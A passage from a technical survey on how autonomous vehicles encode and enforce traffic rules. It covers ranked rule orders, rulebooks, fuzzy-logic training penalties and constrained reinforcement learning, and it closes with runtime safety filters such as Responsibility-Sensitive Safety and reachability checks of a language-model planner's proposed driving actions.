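Ranking progress above the rule against crossing a solid line would get the car past the truck blocking its lane, but it would also make the car cross the line to gain a single metre, for example by overtaking a queue at a red light. A narrower fix is to keep the line rule above progress and add a well-defined legal exception for a blocked lane, which lets the car pass the truck but not the queue. Either way, someone has to make the choice deliberately, because a ranking that looks sensible rule by rule can leave a car stuck.

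### Turning a strict order into one number

Strict orders are awkward to compute because the usual method solves one optimisation problem per rule, from the highest priority down, and each new problem must preserve the results of the earlier ones. They are also oversensitive to small differences. In an example from Halder and colleagues, a trajectory that violates two rules by 3.005 and 100 ranks above one that violates them by 3.006 and 2, because its violation of the higher-priority rule is 0.001 smaller.

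Their solution has three steps. The first measures how far a trajectory violates each rule, using the negative part of its robustness. The second, quantisation, sorts each violation into one of a few levels, with level 0 reserved for no violation. The third writes the levels as binary digits in a row, with the highest-priority rule on the left. Engineers call this bit-shifting, and each shift of one binary place to the left doubles a number.

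In the paper's example, a vehicle has broken down in the car's lane. Avoiding collisions ranks first, making progress second and staying in the lane third. Collision has two levels (0 and 1) and needs one binary digit, progress has seven levels and needs three, and lane has four levels and needs two. Placing these digits in rank order gives a score of 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane, and the car takes the option with the lowest score.

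| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane | Binary | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 001 01 | 5 |
| Passes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 001 10 | 6 |
| Gets furthest but does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 001 11 | 7 |
| Stays in the lane without passing | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 101 00 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 100 00 | 48 |

The worst possible score without a collision is 4 × 6 + 3 = 27, which is below 32, so no gain in progress or lane-keeping can justify a collision. The planner has to minimise only one number, but the result still depends on how the rules are ranked. If lane-keeping ranked above progress, staying behind the vehicle would score 5 and passing it would score 9.

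Quantisation allows a little of the trading between rules that a strict order prevents. If two trajectories fall into the same level on a higher rule, the choice between them depends on a lower rule, and the chosen trajectory may be slightly worse on the higher one. Halder and colleagues found that using more levels made these errors smaller in 10,000 randomly generated test problems.

They then tested the planner in simulation with twelve ranked rules. At a busy junction, the car moved aside for an ambulance, returned to its lane, braked hard when an impatient driver cut in, and followed that driver through. It could leave its lane because making way for an ambulance ranks third and staying in the lane ranks sixth. But keeping to the schedule ranks last, so under this order the car would wait behind the stopped truck.

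Across 1,750 simulated scenarios, the planner took 0.38 seconds on average, against 4.9 seconds for the rule-by-rule method. The rule-by-rule method found no solution in 51.3 per cent of scenarios and gave nearly the same results as the planner in the rest. The comparison may understate how well the rule-by-rule method can perform, since both methods ran on a solver that samples trajectories at random, and the rule-by-rule version had to discard every sample that undid an earlier result. The planner is still too slow for use on the road, because it plans in steps of 0.2 seconds and would have to run about twice as fast.

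### Rulebooks and partial orders

A strict order makes designers rank every pair of rules, including pairs that the law leaves open, and this quickly becomes unmanageable. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) collected 19 driving rules and noted that they can be ordered in more than 10³⁵ ways.

A partial order can rank some pairs of rules and leave others unranked. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) introduced the rulebook, the version that most later work uses. The team developed it at the self-driving company nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of partially ordered rules, each of which scores how badly an outcome violates it. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which it does better.

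Their main example resembles the stopped truck. Getting past the obstacle ranks first and path length ranks last, with clearance and lane-keeping in between, unranked against each other. Both ways of passing therefore rank above waiting, but the rulebook does not determine whether the car should cross the line or squeeze past. In planning tests for nuTonomy's research car, the engineers tried both orderings. The planned path crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room when clearance ranked above lane-keeping, but stayed in the lane and passed too close when the order was reversed.

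Engineers can complete a rulebook by ranking two unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank into one score, or adding a new rule at the bottom. Censi and colleagues proved that none of these changes reverses a strict preference already in the rulebook. A company could therefore start from an international rulebook and refine it for each country without reversing its strict preferences. Inserting a new rule higher up, however, could reverse existing preferences.

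nuTonomy's production code used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, down to "do not scare farm animals", in about a dozen ranked groups. Chang and colleagues also rank groups instead of single rules, which lets a designer adapt the order to a situation. For an ambulance on duty, for example, they suggest ranking progress above the rules on keeping to one's own side of the road.

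### When several parties have to choose at once

A rulebook for one car treats everyone else's movements as given, but road users react to each other. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) accounts for these reactions using posetal games, in which each player has a partially ordered set of goals.

They applied the method to ships. The international collision rules, known as COLREGS, mostly set out duties between two vessels. One vessel gives way by visibly changing course, and the other "stands on", keeping its course and speed. When three vessels meet, one may have to give way to the second and stand on for the third, and it can't do both. COLREGS put avoiding a collision above strict compliance with these duties, but they don't specify which duty to break.

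In the researchers' scheme, an authority publishes a guideline that contains only the priorities set by law. For ships, avoiding collisions comes first. Giving way and standing on both come below it, with no order between them. Manufacturers may refine this order but not reverse any part of it. They can rank the two duties or add private goals, such as a short route, at the bottom. A solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of routes in which no vessel could do better by changing only its own route.

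Lercher and colleagues proved that refinements can remove solutions but never add any, so a manufacturer's private goals cannot turn an unlawful outcome into a solution. In one encounter between three vessels, 102 solutions respected the law's order. Adding each vessel's own goals left 17, and 6 remained when two of the vessels ranked their duties in opposite ways. Weighted sums lack this property, since changing a single weight can produce entirely new behaviour.

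The researchers then audited the solutions chosen in seven encounters with two to four vessels. For every broken rule, they examined all the other routes available to that vessel. They called a violation "unsatisfiable" if none of those routes would have obeyed the rule. They called it "forced" if some would have, but every route that improved compliance with that rule worsened compliance with another rule that ranked higher or had no set ranking relative to it. No vessels collided, and all 13 violations were certified as forced. In the encounter with 102 lawful solutions, for example, all three vessels broke their duty to stand on by turning to starboard to give way.

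The perfect score follows from the definitions, which makes it less impressive. If a vessel could do better on a broken rule without doing worse on any higher or unranked one, it would prefer that route, and the original routes would not be an equilibrium. The certificates still give a reason for each violation, and a similar check can also identify a vessel that ignores the law. In four further runs, one vessel headed straight for its goal at full speed. The check identified that vessel in three runs; in the fourth, the vessel was supposed to keep its course and speed anyway, so its behaviour was lawful.

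On the road, such a certificate would depend heavily on how the rules are ranked. If getting past the truck ranks first, and the rules on the line and clearance aren't ranked against each other, both crossing the line and squeezing past the truck count as forced. If progress ranks last, neither counts as forced, because the car could have waited without breaking a higher rule. The audit can't show which ranking is right.

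The approach also faces practical obstacles. The audit considers only a fixed list of routes, so it might miss a lawful one. Each vessel commits to its whole route before the encounter begins, whereas drivers adjust constantly. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of participants, and one encounter between four vessels had 164,934. Unlike pedestrians and human drivers, the vessels also follow a common protocol and exchange proposed routes. Lercher and colleagues list driving as future work and expect the approach to carry over because road rules are also written for pairs.

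### Who should set the order

Although they worked for a manufacturer, Censi and colleagues argued that national or global regulations, rather than engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, following an informed public debate. Manufacturers would set the rest. Lercher and colleagues' guideline divides the priorities in the same way, and also ensures that a manufacturer's refinements cannot override the publicly set ones.

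One of nuTonomy's tests shows why the order of the rules matters. The engineers gave the planner false information that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, so that a crash was unavoidable. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault ranked above avoiding others, it stayed in its lane, where it would hit the vehicle at a higher speed. A manufacturer that expects to pay for at-fault crashes has a financial reason to prefer the second order, even though the first makes the crash less severe.

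Manufacturers also profit from cars that don't get stuck, so they have a reason to rank progress highly. If each company privately sets its own ranking of the rules, two cars may treat the same truck differently, and other drivers won't know what to expect.

A public ranking of rules would need a basis, and researchers have tried several. *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design* (2025) divides British and American rules into four levels according to how legally binding they are. But binding force is a poor guide to danger. The paper's examples include a requirement to display number plates and a recommendation to use headlights by day, and only the headlights help to prevent a crash. *DriveCombo* ranks pedestrians' lives first, then emergency vehicles and officers directing traffic, then lights, signs and road markings. Under this ranking, a car should cross the line if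 an officer waves it past the truck. The ranking does not mention progress, so it does not settle whether the car should cross when there is no officer.

Another option is to ask people. Chang and colleagues compared their ranking with human judgements of trajectories in 92 scenarios, and it matched about 81 per cent of the judgements. The typical annotator agreed with the majority only about 84 per cent of the time, so a much higher figure may not be possible. The best order also varied by situation. When several pedestrians came close to the car, the default order favoured swerving to keep the required distance, but most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. The comparison left out progress, so it doesn't show how long people would wait behind a truck.

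These disagreements weigh against having an authority fix a complete order. A partial order avoids some of the difficulty but leaves manufacturers to rank the disputed pairs. As a further safeguard, Halder and colleagues suggest having a remote safety operator or an automated verifier approve each deliberate violation. Without approval, the vehicle carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre. If the approver is a person, a surge of requests could cause the kind of backlog that stranded Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut.

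Even a complete public ranking of the rules would leave manufacturers considerable freedom unless it also fixed the rules' definitions. Chang and colleagues' rule on staying on the correct side of the road originally applied to the whole car. When they changed it to apply only to the car's centre, the outcome of 69 comparisons made with the rulebook reversed. Under the second definition, a car 2 metres wide that goes 0.8 metres over the line to pass the truck commits no violation, because its centre is still on its own side.

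## Building rules into a model during training

A planner that compares trajectories one at a time can apply a ranked list of rules directly, but a neural network has no such comparison step. Engineers who want a network to follow a rule can change what it learns, restrict what it can output, or both. Changing what it learns makes violations less likely, but only restricting the output can rule them out.

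### Turning a rule into a penalty

During training, software repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce a single number, the loss. Normally the loss measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers. To include a rule, engineers add a second term:

loss = prediction error + λ × (1 − truth value of the rule)

The weight λ works as it does in a planner's soft constraint. The truth value needs to vary smoothly. If a rule could only be true or false, a slight change to the network would almost never switch it from false to true, and the software could not determine which way to adjust the network. Fuzzy logics therefore allow truth values anywhere between 0 and 1.

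Suppose a detector examines a traffic light and gives a probability of 0.7 that it is red and 0.6 that it is green. The rule is that a light is not both red and green. Three common fuzzy logics give it different truth values:

| Logic | Truth value of "not both" | Gain from lowering red by 0.01 | Gain from lowering green by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.58 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
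| Gödel | 1 − min(0.7, 0.6) = 0.4 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Łukasiewicz | 2 − 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.7 (at most 1) | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Training follows the gains in the last two columns. Product logic lowers each prediction in proportion to the other. Gödel logic lowers only green, the smaller one. *Gradient-Based Optimization on Gödel Logic as Discrete Local Search* (2025) proves that each training step under Gödel logic changes a single proposition. This makes Gödel logic brittle, as van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020) explain in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*. If red had started at 0.59 instead of 0.7, the correction would have switched from green to red. Łukasiewicz logic lowers both predictions equally but stops once they add up to 1 or less. A detector that reports every label above 0.4 could then report both colours at 0.45 each without a penalty.

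None of these logics identifies which colour is wrong. If the light is green, Gödel logic moves the detector towards the wrong answer, and only the ordinary prediction error, calculated from a human label, corrects this. The detector could also satisfy the rule completely by never reporting either colour.

Rules of the form "if A, then B" have a similar problem. Van Krieken and colleagues point out that training can repair a violation by making B more likely or by making A less likely. Suppose one network both detects the centre line and plans the pass around the stopped truck, and engineers penalise it for breaking "if the line is solid, do not cross it". The network could reduce its penalty by assigning a lower probability to the line being solid. Engineers can prevent this by taking the line's type from the map or from a separate detector that the penalty cannot change.

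### ROAD-R: what penalties changed

The traffic-light rule comes from a dataset that Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) introduced in *ROAD-R*. It contains 22 driving videos of about eight minutes each. Every box around a road user or traffic light has labels from a set of 41, which cover the type of object, what it is doing and where it is. The researchers wrote 243 logical requirements for these labels, 214 of which forbid two labels from occurring together. The requirements rule out all but about 5 million of the roughly 2 trillion possible label combinations.

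Most of these requirements describe what is possible rather than what is lawful. The researchers left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because pedestrians don't always do so, and they kept only requirements that every human-made label in the dataset satisfied.

They then tested six leading detectors trained without the requirements. At every confidence threshold they tried, more than 90 per cent of each detector's predictions broke at least one requirement. All six sometimes reported a light as both red and green. But many of the violations may have been missing labels rather than contradictions. The detectors broke about two requirements per prediction on average, and a detector that assigned no labels at all would break exactly two every time, since it would name neither an object nor a location.

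Adding penalties to the loss often made the detectors slightly more accurate, but it did not significantly reduce the number of predictions that broke a requirement, even at the largest weight the researchers tried, which was 100 times the smallest.

They had more success correcting the output after the detector had finished. They used a solver that treats the 243 requirements as hard constraints and searches for the set of label changes with the lowest total penalty. It took about a thousandth of a second per prediction, and the corrected output always satisfied every requirement. When the solver changed as few labels as possible, accuracy fell slightly. Accuracy held steady or improved when the penalty for changing a label increased with the detector's confidence in that label and its accuracy on labels of that kind.

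Using the penalty and the solver together worked best. For one detector, a standard accuracy score out of 100 rose from 30.78 to 31.78 with the penalty alone and to 31.81 with both. The solver therefore added little accuracy, but only the solver provided the guarantee.

The guarantee covers only consistency, so the corrected output can still be wrong. In the example of the light with red at 0.7 and green at 0.6, suppose the detector's reliability is 0.5 for red lights and 0.7 for green ones. The penalty for removing red is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and the penalty for removing green is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The solver therefore removes red, which leaves the car with a consistent report of a green light. If the light is red, that report is more dangerous than the original contradiction, which a planner could have treated as a reason to slow down.

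### Fitting the rules into memory

Logic-based losses can need more memory than a graphics processor has. The usual method builds a three-dimensional table with an entry for every combination of box, rule and label. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2024) gives an example with 550,000 candidate boxes across ten video frames, 200 rules and 50 labels. Training then needs five such tables, each taking about 20 GiB.

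Most entries in the table are empty because most rules contain only two labels, and even the longest in ROAD-R contains 15. The researchers therefore list, for each label, the rules that contain it. Their program goes through the labels one at a time and updates a much smaller table of boxes and rules. With this method, all 243 rules fit in less than 25 GiB. The usual method could handle at most 40 rules on the same hardware.

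The penalty helped most when human labels were scarce, because a rule provides some of the information that missing labels would have given:

| Share of labelled data used | No rules | Gödel | Łukasiewicz | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.49 | 26.34 | 26.24 | 24.53 |
| 20% | 26.81 | 30.76 | 29.13 | 26.96 |
| 50% | 31.56 | 32.71 | 34.07 | 31.66 |
| 100% | 33.39 | 32.16 | 34.42 | 33.34 |

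Gödel logic raised the score by 3.95 points with 20 per cent of the labels but lowered it by 1.23 with all of them. Product logic barely changed the score in these runs. It did best, however, when Stoian and colleagues added unlabelled video to the 10 per cent of labelled data and switched the penalty on only after a warm-up period, reaching 27.24. The researchers reported the best result each model reached during training, measured on the same videos they used to compare the models, so differences of about a point may be partly luck.

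Rules can also make a classifier harder to fool. Manas and colleagues describe a traffic-sign classifier trained with rules about the shapes and colours of signs. It did much better than an ordinary network on deliberately altered images and about as well on normal ones.

### What an output layer can guarantee

The ROAD-R solver works outside the network, but other researchers build rules into the network's last layer so that training takes them into account. Giunchiglia and colleagues describe one such design, MultiplexNet, which splits a rule into the cases that satisfy it and gives each case its own branch. For the traffic light, one branch would always output "not red" and another "not green". No branch allows both colours, so the network can't output both, whatever its weights and however unusual the scene.

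A penalty provides nothing comparable, even when tests go well. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to identify the visible faces of a die. The rule was to report exactly one of each pair of opposite faces, much like the rule about red and green. They then checked whether slight changes to an image's pixels could make the network break the rule.

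With a product-logic penalty, an automated search found no harmful change for 92.2 per cent of the test images. A verifier, which considers every possible change within the limit, proved the rule for only 3.4 per cent of the images it checked and ran out of time on another 10.3 per cent. A harmful change existed for the remaining images, about 86 per cent. Fuzzy penalties often fall to zero once the network satisfies the rule, which gives the search no information about where a violation might be.

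The researchers' own logic avoids this by always giving every part of the rule some correction, and it raised the verified share to 14.7 per cent. It did much better on some simpler rules. Flinkow and colleagues describe their experiments as purely demonstrative. Networks for driving are far larger than the ones they tested.

An output layer can guarantee that labels follow a rule because it produces the labels. But a layer that kept trajectories to the right of a solid line would still depend on the perception system to locate the line correctly.

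### Rewards for obeying rules

When engineers train a planner by reinforcement learning, they can calculate the reward from a rule's robustness. If the car goes 0.4 metres over the centre line, its reward for that rule is −0.4. A pass-or-fail reward would be the same for a car 1 centimetre over the line as for a car in the middle of the oncoming lane.

Rewards can also help a planner avoid rule violations that lie beyond the few seconds it plans ahead. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car overtaking a long truck on a German motorway as it approaches a no-overtaking sign. The paper's planner looks 2 seconds ahead, so by the time the sign comes within range, the car may have no room to return to the right-hand lane.

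The researchers trained a network called a critic to estimate the total future reward from any position on the road, using the robustness of three motorway rules. A conventional planner then included this estimate when it compared trajectories. The critic's estimates began to fall about 70 metres before the sign, and sooner in the left lane, from which the car would need longer to move over. A version without learning reacted 50 metres before the sign. That version could detect the sign only from 50 metres away, while the critic received the distance to it from up to 100 metres, which may explain part of the difference. The researchers compared maps of these estimates and did not report how often the cars broke the rules.

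Huang and colleagues also had to add a reward for making progress. When the car was rewarded only for compliance, the critic's estimates fell as the car approached its destination, because fewer steps remained to collect rewards.

### Constrained reinforcement learning

A fixed penalty forces engineers to guess how heavily to weigh violations. Constrained reinforcement learning lets them set a limit on violations instead, and the training process works out the weight. In the notation of *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the aim is to

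maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where π is the policy (the model's way of choosing actions), J is its expected total reward, J_C its expected total cost from violations, and d the limit. Training usually handles this by maximising J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d) while adjusting λ, which is known as a Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier rises when violations exceed the limit and falls when they are below it.

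Suppose the limit is an unlawful crossing on 1 per cent of trips, and λ is 10. If 5 per cent of trips include one, the excess is 0.04. With a step size of 100, λ rises by 4 to 14, which increases the penalty for crossing the line. If the rate later falls to 0.5 per cent, λ drops by 0.5. *CRLLK* (2025) applies this method to lane keeping, with separate multipliers for leaving the lane and for collisions. In simulation and on a real vehicle, it outperformed traditional approaches on distance travelled, lane deviations and collisions.

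The limit applies to an average, so it does not guarantee lawful driving in any particular case. Over 10,000 trips, a limit of 1 per cent allows 100 trips with an unlawful crossing. If 100 of those trips involve a truck stopped on a bend in fog, the policy could cross unlawfully on all of them and still meet the limit. Setting the limit to zero would not solve the problem, because the multiplier responds only to violations that occur during training. If no truck ever stops on a foggy bend in the simulator, training does not penalize crossing there.

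Some methods are meant to control individual situations more closely. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes one whose multiplier varies with the situation, so crossing on a blind bend can carry a larger penalty than crossing on a straight road. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), others limit the probability of a violation or the average of the worst outcomes. These methods direct more of the training towards dangerous cases, but the policy is still a trained network. Halder and colleagues note that learned planners typically lack formal guarantees.

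### A driving model before and after rule training

In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) measured how rule rewards affect a driving VLA, which outputs text as well as driving actions. They first trained the model to imitate an automated driver in the CARLA simulator, then used reinforcement learning with three checks based on the British Highway Code: safe speed, following distance, and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists.

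For each scene, the model proposed four actions, and a program projected where each would take the car. An action's base score was its average over the applicable rules, counting 1 for each rule it satisfied and −1 for each it broke. The researchers also added a small bonus for compliance and a penalty for departing from the automated driver's action. Training favoured the highest-scoring actions in each group of four.

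The best of three training variants cut the overall violation rate from 7.07 per cent to 2.41 per cent on about 3,600 test images. Before rule training, the model passed 92.9 per cent of checks overall, but it never slowed down in frames where the give-way rule applied, and it drove too fast in 56.4 per cent of the frames with icy roads. After training with the best variant, it passed both checks every time. Following distance improved much less, and the model still broke that rule in about one applicable frame in ten.

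The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the rules. The second stage of training also penalised departures from the automated driver, and the average throttle error fell from 47 to 19 per cent. A model trained further on imitation alone would have been a useful comparison. Perfect compliance with the give-way rule also depended on rewards for other rules. Violations of the give-way rule rose from 0 to 6.1 per cent when the researchers retrained the model without it, but also rose to 5.4 per cent when they left out only the speed rule and to 4.4 per cent when they left out only the following-distance rule.

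In both training and testing, a separate vision-language model decided which rules applied to each image. If it missed a pedestrian, the give-way check stayed inactive, and a failure to give way could not appear in the violation rate. When active, the check required only that the car begin to slow down, not that it let the pedestrian cross. The driving model also never controlled the car for a full route.

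All three rules favour slowing down, and the most compliant variant braked more than the others. When driving straight, it braked in 38.7 per cent of cases, compared with about 30 per cent for the other two, and accelerated in 4 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent. Dagda and colleagues included no reward for completing a journey, so training would reward a model for getting past a stopped truck only if the automated driver it imitated had done so.

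## Checking decisions against rules while the vehicle drives

After rule training, the driving model that Dagda and colleagues tested still broke the following-distance rule in about a tenth of the frames where the rule applied. A safety filter is meant to catch such violations before the vehicle commits them. The filter needs only the planner's proposed trajectory, so it can work with a network whose inner workings nobody can inspect.

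A filter could also reduce the amount of testing. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) estimated that a human driver has about a one in a million chance of a fatal accident per hour of driving, and argued that society would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing this through test drives would take roughly 30 billion miles, and the testing would have to start again after any change to the planning software. The researchers, from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, instead proposed proving mathematically that the planning is safe.

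### From proposal to action

Suppose the planner proposes that the car pull out, pass the stopped truck and return to its lane. The filter predicts where each detected object could be over the next few seconds. It then checks that the trajectory stays clear of those positions, satisfies the formal rules and leaves the car able to reach safety if the next check fails. If the trajectory passes, it goes to the steering and brakes. Otherwise the filter repairs it or replaces it with a fallback manoeuvre.

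The filter has to prepare the fallback in advance. Suppose it approves the first half-second of the pass, with a fallback of braking and dropping back behind the truck. Half a second later, an oncoming car has sped up and the filter cannot approve the next stretch. The car can use the stored fallback, which already allowed for an oncoming car speeding up. Each time the filter approves a new stretch, it also stores a new fallback. A car that starts in a safe state therefore always has a verified fallback, as long as the predictions cover what other road users do. *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) relies on a proof of this kind.

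A fallback must also end in a state where the car can safely remain. Pek and Althoff call the regions that allow this "invariably safe sets" and show how to approximate them in time proportional to the number of road users. Lin and colleagues suggest that on a motorway the car could follow the vehicle ahead instead of stopping, using a cruise controller that has been proved correct.

Some systems apply the rules before the planner chooses a manoeuvre. Manas and colleagues describe one that looks up the local regulations and removes forbidden manoeuvres from the planner's options, such as overtaking in a no-passing zone.

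### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The model that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care. Its best-known part defines a safe following distance:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's reaction time. While it reacts, the rear car may accelerate at up to a, and it then brakes at b or more. The front car brakes at B at most. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

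Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10 metres at its original speed while reacting, plus 0.25 metres because it may be accelerating. It is then travelling at 21 m/s and needs 441 / 8 = 55.1 metres to stop. The front car needs 400 / 16 = 25 metres. The safe distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres, or about two seconds at 20 m/s, which matches the two-second rule taught to human drivers.

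The distance depends heavily on how hard each car can brake:

| Front car's hardest braking | Safe distance if the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Safe distance if it brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 32.0 m | 13.7 m |
| 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 22.0 m |
| 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | 27.0 m |
| Stops instantly | 65.4 m | 47.0 m |

If rain reduces the rear car's braking from 6 to 4 m/s², it needs another 18.4 metres to stop. The rear car can measure its own brakes, but not those of the car in front. If it assumes the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the actual figure is 10, the front car stops in 5 metres less than expected. In the worst case the formula allows for, the rear car accelerates while reacting and hits the front car at about 23 km/h. If it held its speed while reacting, it would stop about 40 centimetres short of the front car.

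Assuming that the car ahead could stop instantly would remove this risk, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that assumption because it treats every car ahead as stationary, which would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set reasonable values for these parameters.

When the gap becomes too small, RSS lets the rear car accelerate by no more than a during its reaction time, then requires it to brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions starts at a moment when the gap is safe. A collision can happen only after the gap becomes unsafe, and from then on the required braking either restores the gap, in which case the same argument applies again, or stops the car in time. The car can apply the rule to each vehicle around it separately and obey the strictest limit, so a busy road does not require a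 new proof. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked the part of the model that covers movement along a lane and confirmed that no collisions occur under the model's assumptions. The check used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion.

For the stopped truck, a second formula matters more, the one for two cars driving towards each other in one lane. The safe distance has to let both cars stop, and the car in the wrong lane has to brake harder. If the passing car travels at 8 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s², while the oncoming car travels at 14 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s², then with the same reaction time and acceleration as before, the passing car needs 14.4 metres and the oncoming car 44.8, a total of 59.1 metres. If the oncoming driver is human and takes 1.5 seconds to react, the total rises to 85.8 metres. Even that distance only ensures that the cars stop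 before they touch, and doesn't give the passing car enough room to get back into its lane.

Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* summarises its model in five rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, treat right of way as something others give, be cautious where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. The fifth rule overrides lane markings. If an object suddenly appears in the car's path, the car must swerve across the line if the next lane is free and there is no other way to avoid a crash. The rule does not allow the car to cross the line for a truck it detected from 100 metres away, because it can stop instead.

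### Computing every position others could reach

RSS uses formulas worked out in advance for particular situations. Reachability analysis instead computes every position each road user in the current scene could occupy at each future moment. The filter then checks whether the car's own path overlaps any of these positions.

Suppose passing the truck takes 6 seconds and ends 50 metres further along the road, and an oncoming car approaches at the speed limit of 14 m/s. If the oncoming car keeps to the limit, it can travel at most 84 metres in that time, so the pass needs 134 metres of clear road. If it might instead accelerate at 3 m/s² throughout, it could travel 138 metres, and the pass would need 188. With 150 metres of clear road, the filter would allow the pass only under the assumption that other drivers obey the speed limit.

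Calculating exactly which positions real vehicles could reach would take too long. *The accident preventers* (2020), a press release from the Technical University of Munich, explains that the university's software instead uses simplified models that can move more freely than real cars and pedestrians. The predicted positions therefore include every position a real road user could reach and some it could not. The extra positions make the car more cautious but never less safe.

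The same simplification is less safe when the filter applies it to its own car. Lin and colleagues compute the positions their car could reach while avoiding other traffic and obeying the rules, again with a simplified model that can do more than the car can. If there are no such positions, the car certainly has no acceptable action. If there are some, the car may still be unable to reach them, so a planner has to find a trajectory through them that the car can drive. Otherwise, the car has to use its fallback.

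### Limiting the loss of margin, and repairing a trajectory

Control barrier functions avoid computing sets of future positions. An engineer defines a safety margin h that is positive in safe states, and the filter limits how quickly the car may use it up. For a car approaching the stopped truck, h could be the distance to the truck, minus the car's braking distance, minus 2 metres to spare. The filter then enforces

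rate of change of h ≥ −k h

With k = 1 per second, the car may use up its margin at a rate of no more than the whole remaining margin per second. At 10 m/s, with brakes that can manage 4 m/s², the limits are as follows:

| Distance to truck | Margin h | What the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 15.5 m | Accelerating by up to 2.2 m/s² |
| 22 m | 7.5 m | Braking by at least 1 m/s² |
| 14.5 m | 0 m | Braking by at least 4 m/s² |

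If the planner's choice is outside the limit, the filter replaces it with the nearest allowed value. The intervention therefore starts gently and grows stronger, whereas a filter that only accepts or rejects might do nothing until it has to brake hard. A suitable margin can be difficult to find. The one here works because full braking always keeps h from shrinking, but a single formula may not be enough when there is a cyclist on one side and an oncoming car on the other. Lin and colleagues mention a variant that uses a backup controller, but they describe reachability analysis as the most widely used method for checking automated vehicles on the road.

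Trajectory repair keeps the acceptable beginning of a plan and recomputes the rest. If a plan to overtake a truck would bring the car back in too close to the truck's front, the repaired plan could pull out in the same way and return half a second later. The car then avoids an emergency manoeuvre over a small error. But the repaired trajectory has to pass the same checks, and the car still needs a fallback in case it can't find a valid repair in time.

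### From Pittsburgh and Munich to language models

In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) tested such checks on an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) extended the approach to arbitrary urban traffic. They aimed for "legal safety", meaning that the vehicle never causes an accident as long as other road users obey the traffic rules. They added their filter to existing planners and tested it on critical scenes recorded in city traffic. The car carried out only safe trajectories, even when they gave it a planner that was unaware of other road users.

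According to TUM, the software looked three to six seconds ahead and let the car follow only routes with a verified emergency manoeuvre. The tests TUM describes were simulations based on data from drives in Munich. The related study *Fail-Safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* also demonstrated fail-safe trajectories on a real vehicle.

Lin and colleagues applied this method to a planner that is even harder to trust, a language model. Their system, SANDRA, gives the model a text description of the traffic scene and prompts it to rank its three best actions. Each action combines a speed choice (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a lane choice (stay, left or right). A program turns the first action into a temporal-logic formula and can add three German traffic rules, on following distance, braking without reason and speed limits.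 Reachability analysis then tests whether the car could carry out the action safely. If not, the program tries the next action, and if all three fail, the car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre.

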